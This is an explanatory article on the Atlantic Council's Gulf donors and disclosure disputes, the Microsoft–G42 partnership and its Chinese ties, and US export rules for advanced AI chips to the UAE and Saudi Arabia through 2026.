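# The Atlantic Council on Gulf AI ambitions and US–UAE technology deals

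## The Atlantic Council, its Middle East work and its Gulf funding

The Atlantic Council is a nonprofit think tank in Washington, DC, that publishes research and commentary on foreign policy and hosts events for officials, executives and scholars. Its staff and outside contributors have written about plans by the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia to become centers of artificial intelligence (AI), and about how much American technology the United States should let them have. The UAE is among the Council's largest donors, and several American companies with AI business in the Gulf also donate.

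In *The Atlantic Council at 65, the US at 250*, John F.W. Rogers, the Council's chair, and Frederick Kempe, its president and chief executive, trace the organization to a meeting in July 1961, weeks before the Berlin Wall went up. Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked a group of statesmen there to create a single independent voice for the alliance between the United States and Europe. The Council's programs have since spread to every region.

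### Who writes about the Gulf

Much of the Council's writing on the Gulf comes from its Rafik Hariri Center and Middle East Programs, whose senior director is William Wechsler. The programs have two parts, according to the Atlantic Council's *Rafik Hariri Center and Middle East Programs*. The Rafik Hariri Center, named after the former Lebanese prime minister killed in 2005, covers economic and social development. The Scowcroft Middle East Security Initiative, named after the former US national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, covers security. The initiative's recent publications, listed in the Atlantic Council's *Scowcroft Middle East Security Initiative Research & Reports*, are mostly about Iran, China and regional diplomacy. They include a February 2026 brief by Jonathan Fulton on great power competition in the Gulf.

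The Atlantic Council's Middle East programs grew in 2025. In its annual report, the council describes a new MENA (Middle East and North Africa) Futures Lab for work on economics, finance and innovation, and a new effort on relations between Europe and the Gulf states. It counts more than three hundred publications from these programs that year and about a hundred events at its offices, roughly half of them private.

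Many of the shorter pieces appear on MENASource, the Council's blog on the region, which publishes work by staff, fellows and outside contributors. A large share of the fellows are "nonresident", meaning they hold a title at the Council but usually have their main job elsewhere. In 2025, the Council's directory of Middle East experts listed about three current fellows for every current staff member. Each MENASource article carries a disclaimer that its views are the author's own and not those of the Council, its staff or its supporters. The longer reports don't represent the Council's views either, because it takes no positions as an organization. "The Atlantic Council argues" therefore nearly always means that one or two named people argue something, and others who write for the Council may disagree with them.

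The GeoTech Center, which studies technology and geopolitics, belongs to the Atlantic Council's Technology Programs, not its Middle East programs. It is one of five groups there, alongside the better-known Digital Forensic Research Lab, and in 2025 the Technology Programs relaunched its commission on AI. The center had an Emirati connection before its recent work on the Gulf. A partners page the Atlantic Council published around 2021 lists the UAE National Program for Artificial Intelligence, a government body, along with Accenture and Amazon Web Services.

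Kempe, the Atlantic Council's chief executive, writes a weekly column for it, *Inflection Points*, on the problems facing the United States. In a September 2026 column, *Trump and Xi should rethink how to run the AI race*, he urged that the dangers of frontier AI go to the top of the agenda when the American and Chinese presidents met.

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi with links to the Emirati state. Humain is its younger Saudi counterpart, launched in May 2025 and owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Both companies want advanced AI chips, the processors (chiefly Nvidia's) used to train and run large AI models. Gulf states cannot yet make these chips, and the US government restricts their sale abroad. An export license is the government's permission to ship a controlled product to a named buyer or country. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized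 G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026).

### What Gulf donors give

Every spring the Council publishes a list of the donors who gave it cash in the previous calendar year. It sorts them into bands and does not print exact sums. The Atlantic Council's *2025 honor roll of contributors* (2026), from April 2026, is the latest. These are the embassies and state companies from the Gulf on it:

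| Donor | Country | Band for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Embassy of the UAE | UAE | $1,000,000 or more |
| Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC) | UAE | $250,000–$499,999 |
| Emirates Nuclear Energy Company | UAE | $250,000–$499,999 |
| Masdar (renewable energy) | UAE | $10,000–$24,999 |
| Aramco (oil) | Saudi Arabia | $100,000–$249,999 |
| Embassy of Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia | $50,000–$99,999 |
| Embassy of Kuwait | Kuwait | $50,000–$99,999 |

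The Emirati state and its companies gave at least $1.51 million, counting the low end of each band, and the Saudi side gave at least $150,000. The Emirati total could be much higher, because the top band has no upper limit. The UAE embassy is the only foreign government donor in that band, though Britain's foreign ministry was also in it in 2023. Some Gulf money on the list is private or personal. Crescent Petroleum, a family-owned company from the emirate of Sharjah, gave between $500,000 and $999,999, and Sheikh Salman bin Khalifa Al Khalifa, a member of Bahrain's ruling family, gave between $50,000 and $99,999.

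Neither G42 nor Humain is on the list, but their American suppliers and partners are. Microsoft, which has invested in G42, gave between $100,000 and $249,999, and Nvidia gave between $50,000 and $99,999. Both Gulf and American donors' interests are therefore relevant to judging a Council article that favors chip sales to the Gulf, but critics give the American donors much less attention.

Reporting donations in bands, as the Atlantic Council does, is a middling standard of openness. The Middle East Institute (2025), another Washington think tank with Gulf donors, publishes exact figures, including $1,775,000 from the UAE embassy in 2024. In *Big Ideas and Big Money*, Freeman and Cleveland-Stout (2025) surveyed the fifty most influential US think tanks and found that only three give exact amounts and eighteen name no donors at all. The Council lists some donors as anonymous, including five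 who gave $250,000 or more in 2025. Its donor policy allows anonymity only for individuals, so if the Council follows that policy, none of the five is a government.

People arguing about the Council often cite two outside counts of foreign funding, which are easy to confuse. Ben Freeman worked on both.

The earlier count covers 2014 to 2018 and reports Emirati money separately. Freeman published it in *Foreign Funding of Think Tanks in America* (2020) at the Center for International Policy, a research and advocacy group that wants US foreign policy to put more weight on peace and human rights. His colleagues Draper and Palumbo give the main results in *Think Tanks Under the (Foreign) Influence*: the UAE gave $15.4 million to six of the top fifty US think tanks, and the Atlantic Council, the Aspen Institute and the Brookings Institution each received at least $4 million of it.

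The later count, by Freeman and Cleveland-Stout, covers funding from all foreign governments from 2019 to 2023. They made it for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that opposes what it sees as an overly militarized US foreign policy. They found that the Council had received $20.8 million from foreign governments and the companies they own, more than any other think tank in the survey. Brookings came next with $17.1 million. The UAE was the largest donor country, giving $16.7 million across all the think tanks they tracked, but their summary does not show how much of that went to the Council. The Council's own lists show that the UAE embassy and ADNOC together gave it at least $2.5 million in 2022 and 2023. The embassy was in the top band in both the Atlantic Council's *2022 Honor roll of contributors* (2023) and *2023 Honor roll of contributors* (2024), and ADNOC gave at least $500,000 in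 2023.

European governments supply much of the rest. The Atlantic Council said in an earlier statement on foreign funding that non-US governments provided 14 percent of its 2019 revenue, about $5.5 million, and that more than half of that came from NATO members. Britain was the largest government donor at the time.

Both groups that produced the counts disagree with the Council about American foreign policy, Quincy openly so. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) calls the Council a "strident supporter" of war. This disagreement matters less for the totals than it might seem, because Freeman and Cleveland-Stout used think tanks' own published donor lists and took the low end of each funding range. They also wrote that naming a think tank's funders does not impugn its independence.

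### The disputes of 2021 to 2023

One complaint stems from leaked emails of Yousef al-Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington. Draper and Palumbo describe an exchange in which Bilal Saab, then director of a Middle East security initiative at the Council, sent al-Otaiba an advance copy of a report on US policy toward Iran and gave him the chance to suggest corrections. They do not know what, if anything, he changed. In August 2021, two writers from the Center for International Policy argued more broadly in Responsible Statecraft's *Is the UAE buying silence at US think tanks?* that Emirati funding had, "at the very least", bought the opportunity to comment on Council publications before release.

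The access was real, and the Emirati government had strong views on Iran, but it is harder to say whether the money was the reason for the access. Think tank researchers also show drafts to well-informed officials who give them no money, and without the edited text nobody can tell whether any of it changed. Draper and Palumbo report another case from the same ambassador's correspondence. The Center for a New American Security, also in Washington, sent him a proposal for a study of whether the UAE should join an agreement on missile and drone exports, and asked whether it was what he had in mind. The UAE paid $250,000. The finished study favored joining, and al-Otaiba wrote back that it would help push the debate in the right direction. Critics have not produced similar correspondence showing the client, price and conclusion of a Council study.

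The August 2021 article was mainly about the Council's silence on Emirati influence in American politics. Federal prosecutors had just charged Tom Barrack, a friend and fundraiser of Donald Trump, with acting as an unregistered agent of the UAE. The writers found dozens of pieces by Council experts on Russian meddling in American politics, but none on Emirati influence operations. A Council spokesperson answered that its experts have "complete intellectual independence" and that staff had written critically about the UAE and exposed influence efforts, but did not reply when asked for examples.

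That non-reply is awkward for the Council. Still, the comparison the argument needs is missing. By the writers' own account most prominent foreign policy think tanks said little about the UAE's part in the Barrack affair, and they did not check whether those without Emirati money said more. (A jury acquitted Barrack in November 2022.)

In October 2022, the Atlantic Council spent $45,000 to send ten House and Senate staffers to Abu Dhabi for a week, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Atlantic Council Helps Oil-Rich Gulf Nation Peddle Influence in Washington*. The Free Beacon, a conservative news site, had the invitation and the itinerary. The staffers came from committees that oversee energy, climate and spending. The trip's stated aim was "to strengthen the US-UAE energy relationship", and they met the energy and climate ministers and the heads of Mubadala, an Emirati sovereign wealth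 fund, and the Emirates Nuclear Energy Company. Both organizations had given to the Council the year before, as had the UAE embassy, which gave at least $1 million. The itinerary omitted these donations, and a Council official wrote in a filing to Congress that the Council was "funding all aspects of this trip". The Council did not respond to the Free Beacon's questions.

The Council routinely runs congressional trips and also takes staffers to Ukraine every year. This trip stands out because the hosts were Council donors and the paperwork did not mention it. The donors spent a week with people who help write American energy policy and who may not have known that their hosts funded the organizer. It is not known whether anyone told them in person, or whether the trip affected their later work.

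The Council has openly admitted one failure to disclose its funding ties. On January 14, 2023, Kempe published a column on the Council's site and at CNBC defending the UAE's choice of Sultan Al Jaber to preside over that year's United Nations climate summit. Al Jaber ran ADNOC and chaired Masdar. Kempe called him "an ideal choice" and did not mention that both companies sponsored the Council's Global Energy Forum, or that the UAE was a major donor. Responsible Statecraft's *DC think tank addresses undisclosed conflicts of interest* describes the corrections that followed. On January 16 the Council added a note about the two sponsors to the column, and a similar one to an article by a staff member. A day later CNBC added a much harsher note, citing an "obvious conflict of interest" that nobody had disclosed to the network. On January 18 the Council attached ten more notes to a third article,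 about speakers at the forum who were also its sponsors.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The UAE Has Donated Millions to the Atlantic Council* quotes a Council spokesman on the missing disclosure: "That was an oversight." Richard Davidson, the Council's director of strategic communications, told Responsible Statecraft that there had been no effort to conceal anything, since the donors were listed on the website, in the annual report and on signs at the forum. Those listings support his point about secrecy, but a CNBC reader had no reason to look for them, and the Council's own note on the column named the two companies but not the embassy. The episode is weak evidence about Kempe's opinion, since he may well have thought Al Jaber the right man even without the sponsorship. It does count against relying on Council writers to disclose such ties unprompted.

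### The rules for donors

When critics raise these matters, the Council points to its written rules. Its *Intellectual Independence Policy* requires every donor to agree that the Council keeps independent control of the content and conclusions of any work the donor sponsors. The Council lists further rules for government money on a separate page. A board committee must approve the funding, the donor must accept public acknowledgment, and the project should have more than one funder where possible. Before renewing a grant, the Council must affirm that the government respected its independence the last time. Under the same rules, "a government cannot fund a report on itself" or on its relations with the United States.

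That last rule would seem to bar the UAE from commissioning a Council study of Emirati AI policy, but it applies only to individual projects. A government may still support the general work of a center whose staff use other funding to write about that government. Neither page calls for a disclosure in each article that discusses a donor, and Kempe's column had none. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), the GeoTech Center's May 2026 report on the UAE, does include one. It acknowledges Google's funding for the study and states that the UAE embassy supports the center's broader work.

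## The Microsoft–G42 partnership and the question of Chinese ties

In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. The US government helped arrange the deal and expected G42 to drop its Chinese suppliers in return. Writers at the Atlantic Council, members of Congress and researchers who visited the UAE have since disagreed about how far G42, and the UAE as a whole, moved away from China.

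### G42's break with its Chinese partners

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42 and is its controlling shareholder. The company was founded in 2018 and did business with both American and Chinese firms in its early years. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (Lim, 2024) lists TikTok's owner ByteDance and the genetics company BGI among G42's Chinese links. Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company that the US has blacklisted, sold servers and other data center equipment to G42. US officials say Huawei has ties to China's military, which Huawei denies.

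In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Biden administration officials were pressing G42 to cut these ties, according to Fortune (2023). Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, gave way within weeks. He told the Financial Times that G42 could not do much more with its Chinese partners if it wanted closer ties with its American ones: "We cannot work with both sides." Fortune also reported that G42 would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware. In February 2024 G42's investment arm said it had divested all its holdings in China.

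Some in Congress distrusted Xiao himself. He was born in China, became an American citizen and later gave up his US citizenship for Emirati citizenship. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the Commerce Department about Xiao's and G42's affiliations with Chinese companies.

### The terms of the deal

Microsoft (2024) announced the investment on April 15. Its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft made G42's Arabic language model, Jais, available to Azure customers. The companies also promised to support a $1 billion fund for developers. Since G42 pays for Azure, Microsoft will get much of its investment back, according to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf*. G42 also agreed to remove the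 Huawei equipment already in its systems.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo helped broker the deal. She told the New York Times that on emerging technology, "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp." G42 had good reason to listen, because her department issues export licenses for advanced chips.

Microsoft and G42 set out their security promises in an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is a contract between the two companies. They consulted the American and Emirati governments while drafting it. The agreement commits them to US standards on cybersecurity, export controls and checks on who their customers are. According to *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, the deal also reportedly forbids G42 to use Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance, and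 G42 needs Microsoft's permission before it shares the technology with other governments or militaries.

The partnership had two phases. In the first, Microsoft limited the sensitive technology it passed to G42. In the second, as The Japan Times (2024) explained, Microsoft would transfer export-restricted chips and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. The second phase worried Congress much more because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

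### The Emirati minister at the Atlantic Council

Four days after the announcement, the Atlantic Council hosted an interview with Omar Sultan Al Olama, the UAE's minister of state for AI, by Steven Overly, a Politico technology podcast host. According to the Atlantic Council's write-up, Al Olama compared the deal to a "marriage" and described it as a match of cultures as well as technologies. He argued that Microsoft would not have invested with US government backing unless the two sides had a similar mentality and moral outlook.

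Al Olama did not accept the idea that the UAE was now siding with the United States over China when asked about it. He said AI could not be a zero-sum game and that excluding anyone from a global conversation about it was dangerous, because the technology "can go sideways." He pointed out that the nuclear rivals had talked to each other during the Cold War about what they should and should not do.

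The comparison is a reasonable argument for talks with China about AI's dangers. It has little bearing on whether a company with Chinese partners should receive American chips, since the Cold War rivals talked without supplying each other's weapons programs. Al Olama sounded more committed two months later, when he predicted "complete alignment" between the UAE and the United States on AI.

All of this comes from an Emirati official's answers at the event, not the Council's own analysis. The write-up summarizes his answers without assessing them, and it does not mention Huawei.

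### What Council authors write about the Chinese ties

The GeoTech Center's May 2026 report on the UAE covers the subject in three paragraphs. Ray and colleagues credit G42 with real steps, including its reported divestment and the removal of Huawei equipment, but note that Lunate, a separate holding company with the same chairman, took over G42's China investment fund. Other large Emirati companies still work with both Chinese and American partners. Ray and colleagues call this balancing one of the UAE's most significant diplomatic tools and also a source of long-term uncertainty. The report includes the passage about Lunate even though the UAE embassy is one of the center's donors.

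The report makes one error that makes the Emirati position look better than it is. Ray and colleagues write that Xiao said the UAE could not work with both sides, but Xiao was talking about G42's own partners. This matters because much of the dispute is about whether G42's break with China extends to the rest of the Emirati state, and Xiao made no promise about that.

Fulton (2026), *Great-power competition in the Gulf*, takes a much broader view and never mentions AI or G42, but it offers a general explanation of why Gulf governments keep ties with both the United States and China. The brief came from a project the Council ran with the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German foundation affiliated with the Christian Democrats. According to Fulton's summary, its purpose was to prepare informal talks among experts and policymakers in Qatar, the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

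Fulton begins by arguing that the United States is still the only true global power, contrary to the common view that the world is now multipolar. China trades everywhere but has limited political and military reach outside Asia. Beijing barely responded when Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, or when the Houthis attacked ships in the Red Sea. No outside power treats the Gulf as a core interest, which gives Gulf rulers more freedom to make their own choices. They use it to pursue economic development at home and stability around them, and they favor partners who reliably help with both.

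Shared values count for little in this account. The Gulf monarchies have no interest in liberalism at home, but they like the predictable rules and open markets of the American-led order. They have little interest in the alternatives China promotes, though they are happy to keep trading with China.

Fulton therefore objects to calling these states "hedgers". He argues that hedging implies waiting to see which side offers more, whereas Gulf governments are actively building the region they want. He has a point about their motives, but the word more often describes the behavior of keeping useful ties with both the United States and China instead of choosing one, and his own evidence fits that description well.

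His argument about interests is more useful for judging G42. If the company turned to American technology because doing so served its interests, it will stay only while that technology is clearly better. Emirati officials repeatedly told the CSIS group in private that America's technological lead was the key reason they were willing to give up Chinese AI.

China is still competing for their business. A Microsoft representative told the group that Huawei was exploiting every delay in American chip approvals to win back Emirati officials. In a 2024 Atlantic Council report, Fulton and Michael Schuman argued that China had begun using its regional influence to upset American policy. Huawei's sales effort is consistent with that argument, but any company seeking customers would probably do the same.

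### What Congress and the White House disagreed about

According to Lim, Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, defended the deal at a public event in June 2024, calling it a "positive development" because it pushed Huawei out. He said the United States wanted trusted digital infrastructure in countries where it had a strong military or economic presence.

Two Republican committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, wrote to the White House on July 10 that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese entities, including some working to evade US sanctions and export controls (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2024). They asked for an official intelligence assessment of those ties before the partnership went further, and for the results before G42 received any technology. They also wrote that the second phase would need much stronger safeguards than the first.

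Ray and colleagues quote the chairmen's fear that American technology could reach the Chinese Communist Party, from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release *McCaul, Moolenaar Underscore Potential Risks, Request Intelligence Briefing* (2024). On its own, the quote makes the chairmen sound more hostile to the deal than they were. Moolenaar's committee, the House Select Committee on the CCP, also wrote in its *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024) that the deal "could be very positive for America", though it wanted the government to vet the agreement first.

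Chhabra and the chairmen disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Chhabra defended the removal of Chinese equipment, which the chairmen also wanted. The chairmen were asking what would stop American chips and model weights from leaking once G42 had them, and Chhabra did not address that in his remarks about Huawei.

### What the visitors found

The CSIS study is the closest outside look at the partnership. Its four authors traveled to the UAE in late 2024 with a group of American scholars. They interviewed senior Emirati officials and executives from both companies, and toured a data center. The UAE embassy in Washington suggested and helped arrange some of their meetings.

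Much of what the visitors learned supports G42. A company representative told them that G42 had scrapped between $1.7 billion and $2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, though another admitted that a good part of it had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials said that Microsoft staff had watched workers remove and discard Huawei equipment. G42 and Microsoft representatives said the data center's security matched normal American commercial standards. The visitors found nothing to contradict this, but they doubted that commercial standards anywhere would keep out a determined foreign state.

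The authors are blunter about Lunate than the GeoTech Center is, concluding that moving G42's Chinese investments to a company with the same chairman looks more like "reorganization" than true divestment. That is a fair criticism of how G42 presented the change, but the security problem is smaller than it sounds, because a passive shareholding in ByteDance does not give ByteDance access to Microsoft's chips. The transfer mainly suggests that G42's leaders were willing to give up Chinese investments held by one company while keeping them in another.

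The state-owned telecommunications company e& is a more practical concern. At the time it owned 40 percent of Khazna, the developer building Microsoft's AI data centers in the UAE, and G42 owned the rest. In February 2024 e& signed an agreement with Huawei to make its infrastructure, including its data centers, more energy efficient. According to the Atlantic Council's analysis, public statements did not make clear whether this work would affect American-run sites in the country. The analysis also described China's lack of public complaint about the removal of Huawei hardware as odd, and raised the possibility that the two governments had a quiet understanding. China's silence is thin evidence for this, since China was the UAE's largest trading partner and may have preferred to avoid a quarrel.

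One senior Emirati official told the group that in sensitive technology "decoupling is the right word", while another called a complete break with China "anathema". The two statements are compatible if the UAE means to separate only its AI sector from China, but nobody had defined where that sector ends or whether it includes 5G networks. The CSIS paper recommended supporting projects that Microsoft leads, being more careful about the UAE's wider ambitions, and asking what the government was doing about companies other than G42.

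### The missile report

On October 25, 2025, the Financial Times published a much more serious allegation. According to Middle East Eye's summary, *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had given technology to Huawei, which passed it to China's military. Sources told the Financial Times that the technology included software to optimize missile flight, and that China used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. It was unclear whether G42 knew about the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any laws.

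The report remains unconfirmed and relies on anonymous sources describing intelligence that outsiders can't examine. Neither Middle East Eye's account nor FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025) includes G42's reply to the allegation. When asked about China, G42 generally says that it has cut its ties and protects what American partners give it. Xiao told Fortune in November 2023 that G42 made sure no sensitive information leaked from its data center link in the United States. That does not address a transfer of G42's own technology, in or before 2022, to a company that was then its supplier.

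The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington national security institute, acknowledged that the report was unconfirmed but urged the Trump administration to review the intelligence and consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. It also suggested that the United States might have unwittingly allowed funding for Chinese missile technology. The dates don't support this in Microsoft's case, because its $1.5 billion came two years after the reported intelligence.

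If the allegation is true, it strengthens the case that McCaul and Moolenaar made in 2024. The best-known condition of the Microsoft deal, the removal of Huawei equipment from G42's buildings, would not stop G42 from sending software to Huawei. Only the contract's controls on sharing technology could do that, and only if someone checks that G42 obeys them. If true, the allegation would also mean that the US government had this intelligence while it was helping to broker the deal, and either gave it little weight or saw it as another reason to pull G42 away from China. Ray and colleagues, writing seven months after the Financial Times, do not mention the allegation.

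### Where the partnership stands

Objections in Congress have continued under Trump. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee wrote that Xiao had deepened G42's ties with companies linked to China's military, including Huawei and BGI. Meanwhile, the American government has become more closely involved with G42. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* cites a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that a former CIA operative who had investigated G42's Chinese links later helped Abu Dhabi meet Washington's security demands. The same month, the United States cleared G42 to buy unlimited advanced chips if it becomes an American company within nine months, according to Mattone's *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026). Critics fear that G42 could rent Chinese users remote access to the computing power.

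Microsoft has kept spending. In November 2025 Microsoft put its total for the UAE at $15.2 billion between 2023 and 2029, and gave this breakdown:

| Spending | 2023–2025 | 2026–2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Stake in G42 | $1.5 billion | none listed |
| Data centers and other capital spending | more than $4.6 billion | more than $5.5 billion |
| Local operating costs and cost of goods sold | more than $1.2 billion | almost $2.4 billion |
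| Total | just over $7.3 billion | more than $7.9 billion |

Nearly half of the headline figure therefore covers Microsoft's spending through the end of 2025. The stake in G42 is only about a tenth of the total. Most of the rest pays for data centers, for which Microsoft obtained chip licenses under both Biden and Trump.

After the Iran war began in February 2026, attacks hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain and the UAE, but Microsoft still said in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030. Warner (2026), in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*, called the plan a vote of confidence in the region. According to Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026), Smith still sat on G42's board and said that Microsoft was adding to its prewar plans. Microsoft also works with Saudi Arabia's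 Humain and Qatar's Qai but does not plan to invest in either company. Smith would not break the $10 billion down by country, citing security among other reasons. Microsoft had already promised the UAE more than $7.9 billion for 2026 to 2029, so the new figure probably consists largely of earlier commitments.

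## The case for exporting AI chips to the Gulf

Microsoft's investment gave G42 a powerful American partner, but neither company could bring advanced AI chips into the UAE without an export license. Between 2023 and 2026, the US government went from cutting off the supply to exempting the UAE's main buyers from licenses. During that period, four writers for the Atlantic Council argued for closer AI ties with the Gulf, each for a different reason.

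### From a cutoff to an exemption

In late 2023 the Biden administration stopped exports of advanced chips to the Gulf because politicians in both parties worried about Saudi and Emirati links to China. In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) write that the administration later let some chips through but was divided over AI partnerships with authoritarian governments. It never reached a broader deal.

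In its last days in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world into three tiers. *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025), a Council on Foreign Relations column, lists Japan and Britain among the close allies that the rule exempted, and China, Russia and Iran among the countries under the strictest controls. The UAE and Saudi Arabia were in the middle tier of some 150 countries, which would have faced caps on chip imports. On May 13, 2025, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. This removed the planned caps but left the 2023 license requirement in place.

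That same week, during Trump's tour of the Gulf, the UAE unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus, a planned 5-gigawatt data center site in Abu Dhabi. G42 is developing its first large part, the 1-gigawatt Stargate UAE, with Nvidia and other American companies, according to Hancock's *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (2026). Under a preliminary agreement with Washington, the UAE would import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025. That figure comes from *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*, an analysis by the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington.

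The licenses came slowly. In October 2025 Nvidia reportedly received its first licenses under the deal, for American customers in the UAE. In November the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for G42 and Humain. G42's maximum equaled 7 percent of the 500,000 chips a year in the preliminary deal.

The comparison slightly understates the approval, because the 500,000 also included chips for American companies in the UAE. G42 itself had sought 100,000 a year in earlier discussions, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), so it was approved for about a third of what it wanted for one year. Humain had spoken of 600,000 over three years. By July 2026, only a "first batch" of the approved chips, of unknown size, had reached G42.

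In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperates on supplies for AI, from minerals to chips. Israel, the UAE and Qatar had joined by April 2026, but Saudi Arabia had not. Membership does not replace an export license and is not required to get one. G42 still needed licenses after the UAE joined, and Humain won its approval although Saudi Arabia was not a member.

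The largest change came on July 10, 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export licenses. BIS justified it by the UAE's help in the Iran war, its investment in the United States and its own controls on sensitive trade. The rule moved the UAE into a favored group of countries, but for AI chips the exemption depends on the buyer:

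| Buyer | License needed for advanced AI chips? |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No, until April 6, 2027 |
| Eight approved US companies and their UAE subsidiaries | No |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favorably |
| Other Emirati companies, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless BIS approves them |
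| Humain and other Saudi buyers | Yes |

*US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the list includes the American companies Amazon, Apple and xAI. G42 and Core42 can buy now, but to keep their exemption after April they must become American companies or apply again, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026). The rule does not define what becoming an American company means, so the requirement is unclear to outsiders. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that the rule does not generally ease chip exports to the UAE, while Just Security calls the access of the UAE government and G42 "near-unfettered". Both are right, because the list is short but includes the companies most likely to build very large data centers.

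### What has changed since July

Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to lead the Singapore company Megaspeed. Megaspeed is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and it rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centers to Chinese companies.

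Days later the administration issued a rule against such rentals. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS (2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers anywhere in the world now need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already provide that much to such companies have 90 days to get a license. The rule took effect on November 19 and formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a year and a half after the announcement that it would not be enforced.

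The new requirement appears to cover G42 despite its July exemption. BIS noted in the July rule that approved buyers are still subject to its separate license requirements based on how a product will be used, and the new requirement is one of these.

Saudi Arabia has no similar exemption, so Humain must keep applying for licenses as it expands, including for the roughly 27,000 Nvidia chips it announced in October. Morgan Lewis expects the UAE rule to be the template if Washington considers exemptions for other Gulf states. Congress may oppose looser rules. Hancock reports that after Huang's resignation, senior members of both parties pressed for chip controls in this year's defense policy bill.

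### Four articles without a funding note

None of the four Council articles on these questions mentioned the Council's Gulf donors. The omission matters most for Frederick Kempe, who runs the Council. He wrote about chip sales to the UAE in a year when the UAE embassy and Nvidia were both Council donors, and he had already been through the corrections of January 2023. Joze Pelayo also works for the Council. Akash Wasil and Judd Olanoff are outside contributors and may not have known who the donors were, but the Council's editors did.

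### Wasil: agree on security first

Shortly before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Akash Wasil, a researcher at the Canadian think tank Center for International Governance Innovation, wrote *Advancing US national security through Middle East AI negotiations* for the Atlantic Council. The paper starts from the premise that countries with leading data centers will have outsized influence over how the world governs AI. Saudi Arabia and the UAE both planned to double their data center capacity within a few years.

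Wasil's other premise was that thieves can copy model weights from a data center, either during training or while the model is serving users. They could then adapt the model for malicious purposes or use it to speed up their own research. He therefore wanted the United States, the UAE and Israel to hold talks on protecting data centers and weights. India might join, and Saudi Arabia could join later, through quiet diplomacy if necessary, because it has no formal relations with Israel.

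Washington did pursue security, but mostly one buyer at a time. It made the November 2025 approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The Middle East Institute urged the Commerce Department to publish these requirements so that other buyers would know what to expect. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners, including Israel, the UAE and Qatar, came closer to Wasil's forum by signing the San Francisco Declaration under Pax Silica. According to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026), the declaration establishes a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure need protection and proposes five working groups. The declaration is still far from a set of shared security standards.

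Wasil's plan is weak on enforcement because he did not say what the United States should withhold from a partner whose data centers fell short. Export licenses were the obvious tool. Just Security argues that the July rule gave up that tool for the exempt buyers, leaving the government with less visibility and legal authority if someone tries to steal model weights from a Gulf data center. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, who has an obvious interest in the matter, maintains that the change will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*).

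If Wasil's first premise is right and hosting the best data centers brings influence, the United States has a reason to keep them at home, though he did not draw that conclusion. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, both fellows at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would let American companies build some data centers in the Gulf but bar them from moving their largest and most sophisticated operations there.

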